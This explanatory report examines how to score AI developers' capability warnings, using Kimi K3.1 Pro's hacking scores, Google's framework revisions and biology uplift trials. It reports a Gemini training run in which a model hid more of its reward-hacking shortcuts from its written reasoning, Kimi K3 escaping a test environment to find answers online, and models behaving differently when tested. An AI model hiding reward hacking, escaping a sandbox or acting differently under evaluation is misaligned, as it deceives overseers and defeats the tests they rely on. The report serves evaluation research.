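The original worry was about what the extra training would produce if Moonshot did nothing, and the 90.5% score supports it. The fall to 81% shows what the remedy achieved, so it isn't evidence against the worry. If Moonshot had published only the lower score, a later reader could not have separated the effect of the training from the effect of the remedy.

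A more effective remedy would have made the lower score more misleading. If the cuts had brought the model back to 33%, someone looking only at released models would have concluded that the extra training had not improved its hacking and that removing the data had been wasted effort.

The cuts were a weak remedy. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 points more than K3, and they removed fewer than 10 of those points. An attacker might recover the difference by trying more often. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, a score of 81% after three attempts would imply about 43% per attempt, and five attempts would solve 94% of the tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less. But attackers can also modify the model, and could try to train the missing skills back into it.

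The cuts probably averted even less harm than the scores suggest, because attackers could choose another model. DeepSeek's open model solved 85.7% of the tasks, so releasing Moonshot's 90.5% version would have raised the best score among these open models by about 5 points, not 9.5. Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it argued that open models help defenders check old software.

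Moonshot could make the comparison only because it had trained a version with the security material. Leaving data out of training cannot be undone by changing a setting, but many other safeguards are easier to remove for a test. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, can be switched off. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the British and American governments tested closed American models with such safeguards disabled when they assessed Kimi K3.

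This makes the usual definition of a threshold ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines its levels by what models could do without additional mitigations. For a model with a filter, that means the model with the filter off. For K3.1 Pro, it could mean either the 90.5% version or the 81% version. The lower figure is the right one for deciding how to protect the released model, and the higher one for judging the warning. If a developer never trains a version on the dangerous data, the higher figure will never exist.

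### How a score can lose its meaning

The Kimi score fell because the model's ability fell. A score can also fall while the behaviour it is meant to measure gets worse, which is the gaming version of Goodhart's law.

Google found an example in one of its own training runs. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful answers, and a model may earn the reward through an unintended shortcut, such as writing code that works only on the tests used to check it. This is called reward hacking. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

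*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the answers became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table applies this to a run that started with 100 shortcuts, assuming the suspicious features are a fair measure of how many there were.

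| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Someone tracking only hacking words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, so most of the drop in hacking words must have come from something else, perhaps blander or briefer descriptions.

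The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. The run that penalised the reasoning was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the exact figures may not apply to larger runs. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

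Cheating can also raise a score. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from the closed environment where it was taking a test and found the answers online. Its answers were then weak evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure, but the escape was a sign of hacking skill. A tester who simply deletes such a result loses this more worrying evidence.

Developers have reason to prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, since a high one may bring expensive safeguards or delay a release. Testing less thoroughly can lower the score without falsifying anything. Under the same simple assumption as before, K3.1 Pro would solve 81% of its tasks in three attempts but only about 43% in one. If a policy required safeguards at 50%, the number of attempts would decide whether the model needed them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

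Supervisors who suspect that a bank is disguising its risks can send inspectors. Outside testers can similarly examine an AI model using methods that the developer did not choose. They would need access to the version without safeguards, because if they test only the public version and find it harmless, they cannot tell whether the safeguards work well or the model was never dangerous.

### A threshold that changed

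How a test score relates to later harm also depends on what the developer does at each capability level, and developers revise their rules for this. Google, for example, has published at least four versions of its framework.

| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Critical levels for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims |
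| 3.0 | September 2025 | Sharper definitions of the critical levels |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels in some areas, and stricter security for misuse risks |

The entries for the two oldest versions come from AGORA's summaries, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions of critical levels in version 3.0 to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. A sharper definition can change whether a model counts as having reached a critical level, even if the model itself has not changed. A count of the Google models that have reached a critical level since 2024 would therefore combine results based on different definitions.

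Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a tracked level now also gets an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it reaches the critical level. The summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds that the new security standard for misuse risks is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminal ones, as well as ordinary thieves.

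If two equally capable models reach a critical level, one under version 3.0 of Google's policy and the other under version 3.1, the later model should do less damage, because Google will have started protecting it sooner and will guard it better against theft. A scorer who compared the two might conclude that the critical level was set too low and raise it, which would weaken the protection that made the later model safer. Lucas's critique of economic models applies here with little change, because the relation between score and harm depends on the policy in force.

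These revisions are not a sign of bad faith. Google should replace a poor definition even if doing so makes the record less tidy, and acting earlier is probably an improvement. But with each new version, the developer should report how previous models would have fared under it. This would take little work, because the developer already has those models' test results, and it would let a scorer distinguish changes in the models from changes in the rules.

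Researchers in Wisconsin's schools compared students just above and just below a cutoff, who were nearly identical. Capability thresholds do not allow the same comparison for AI models. There are only a few models, and developers weigh many tests together. Google also says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so models just below the threshold already have them.

### Trials with novices

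A model's test score is weak evidence of what a person could do with the model's help. Uplift trials measure this directly by comparing people who use AI with people who don't, and some of the most careful trials are in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. Active Site randomly assigned some of the 153 novice participants to use large language models. The tasks together stood in for viral reverse genetics, a way of making a virus from a copy of its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

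Only 5.2% of participants with AI completed the whole workflow, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. They did better than participants without AI on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

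The result for the whole workflow is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the groups were about equal in size, 5.2% is four people. If 5% of novices could finish without AI, a trial this large would probably have missed a doubling to 10%, and would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the rate to about 20%.

AI helped much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only ordinary internet access. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, where the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

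The two studies are compatible. A chatbot can supply a fact or a piece of code, but it cannot steady a beginner's hands, and it cannot notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy unless the beginner knows to ask. A developer who set a threshold using only computer tests would therefore tend to overestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory. That error is on the side of caution, at least for novices. Neither study provides much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from better information.

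The laboratory trial is also the closest thing to a test of the 2025 biological warnings. Its results fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's cautious wording fairly well. Neither company had claimed that the models of that summer had turned beginners into competent virologists, a claim the results would count against.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the results came out in February 2026, some months after the trial ended. A developer who waits for such a trial before deciding on safeguards will be relying on results from an older model. The trials are better suited to checking old warnings and finding out which cheap computer tests best predict what people can do in a laboratory.

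Uplift is also only one part of the risk. Suppose ten people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, that number rises to 0.14. If easy access to AI also raises the number of people trying to 100, it rises to 1.4. If nobody tries, the uplift adds nothing. A trial with volunteers measures added capability, but it cannot show how many people would try to make a virus, whether they could spread it, or how doctors and health agencies would respond. Estimating the harm that would have followed requires estimates of those as well.

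### A record that someone could score

Developers could make future warnings much easier to judge. They would have to decide what to record before anyone knows how things turn out.

The warning should be conditional and have a date. For example, a forecaster might write: "If an open-weight model solves 80% of this hacking test by June 2027 and has no effective safeguards, there is a 60% chance that criminals will use it to break into at least 50 companies within a year. If software makers fix the flaws on our list first, the chance is 20%."

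In May 2026, Anthropic warned about what would happen if someone released a model as capable as Mythos Preview without strong safeguards. Five months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which it said was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. One side could say that this release met the warning's condition and start counting the time until the predicted harm, while the other could say that the model was not yet capable enough. Naming a test and a required score in the warning would have settled in advance which models counted.

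Only one of the conditions will hold, however well the forecasts are worded. A company that predicts disaster unless it adds safeguards will add them, so its prediction of disaster without them goes untested. Because the forecasts are probabilities, scorers would also need dozens of them, preferably about conditions that the forecaster does not control.

Developers should also archive their pre-mitigation results, along with the tests, the number of attempts and the tools the model had. For safeguards built into training, this means keeping a comparison version like Moonshot's, which can be expensive. Training a pair of small models would be cheaper, but a small model may lack the dangerous ability regardless of its training data.

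Archived scores become less useful over time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one test of cyberattacks, so an archive of those scores could not show which model was closest to being dangerous. A test on which one model already scores 90.5% leaves little room to distinguish a better one. People also learn to get more out of old models, so an archived score is a lower limit on what the model could do. Keeping the unprotected model would allow new tests later, but thieves might try to steal it.

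Wisconsin's school warnings were hard to interpret because information about the responses to them was missing. A log of responses should record who received the warning, what they did and when, and whether they had already planned to do it. For a hacking warning, the log would include which flaws software makers repaired and how soon users installed the repairs.

Companies may not want to disclose repairs they made privately, and a public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. An auditor could hold the log and publish it after a delay, but would still depend on what companies choose to report. The log would also be a better record of what companies did than of what effect it had. A million blocked requests might include a thousand from serious attackers or none, since students and security staff ask about the same things.

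The most informative comparison would be with an open-weight model that is about as capable as the protected one but lacks safeguards. Such a model would be the closest equivalent to the ignored alarms in the earlier example of 100 alarms. Kimi K3 looked like a candidate. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in the governments' assessment, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

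But K3 was much less capable than the top American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for those models. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. A quiet few months after K3's release would therefore be little evidence of what the American models would have done without safeguards. K3.1 Pro is a better match for them, but Moonshot AI removed some of its hacking skill before releasing the weights, which anyone can now download from the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

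Even an open-weight model that perfectly matched the original would arrive later, after defences had improved. Suppose a company warns that an unprotected model would let attackers break into 1,000 of the 10,000 organisations that use a piece of flawed software. By the time an equally capable open-weight model appears, 7,000 organisations have installed a repair, and attackers break into 300 of the rest. A scorer who compares 300 with 1,000 will think the company exaggerated more than threefold, although its estimate was right for the month of the warning.

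The log of responses would help to correct this. Attackers broke into 300 of the 3,000 organisations that had not installed the repair, or 10%, the same as the original risk. That figure is probably too high an estimate for the organisations that did install it. The slowest organisations probably have weaker defences of other kinds, attackers who find fewer easy targets will concentrate on those that remain, and attackers may have learned to use AI better during the delay. A scorer could reduce these errors by comparing organisations of similar size and security that installed the repair at different times for some unrelated reason, such as a supplier's release schedule.
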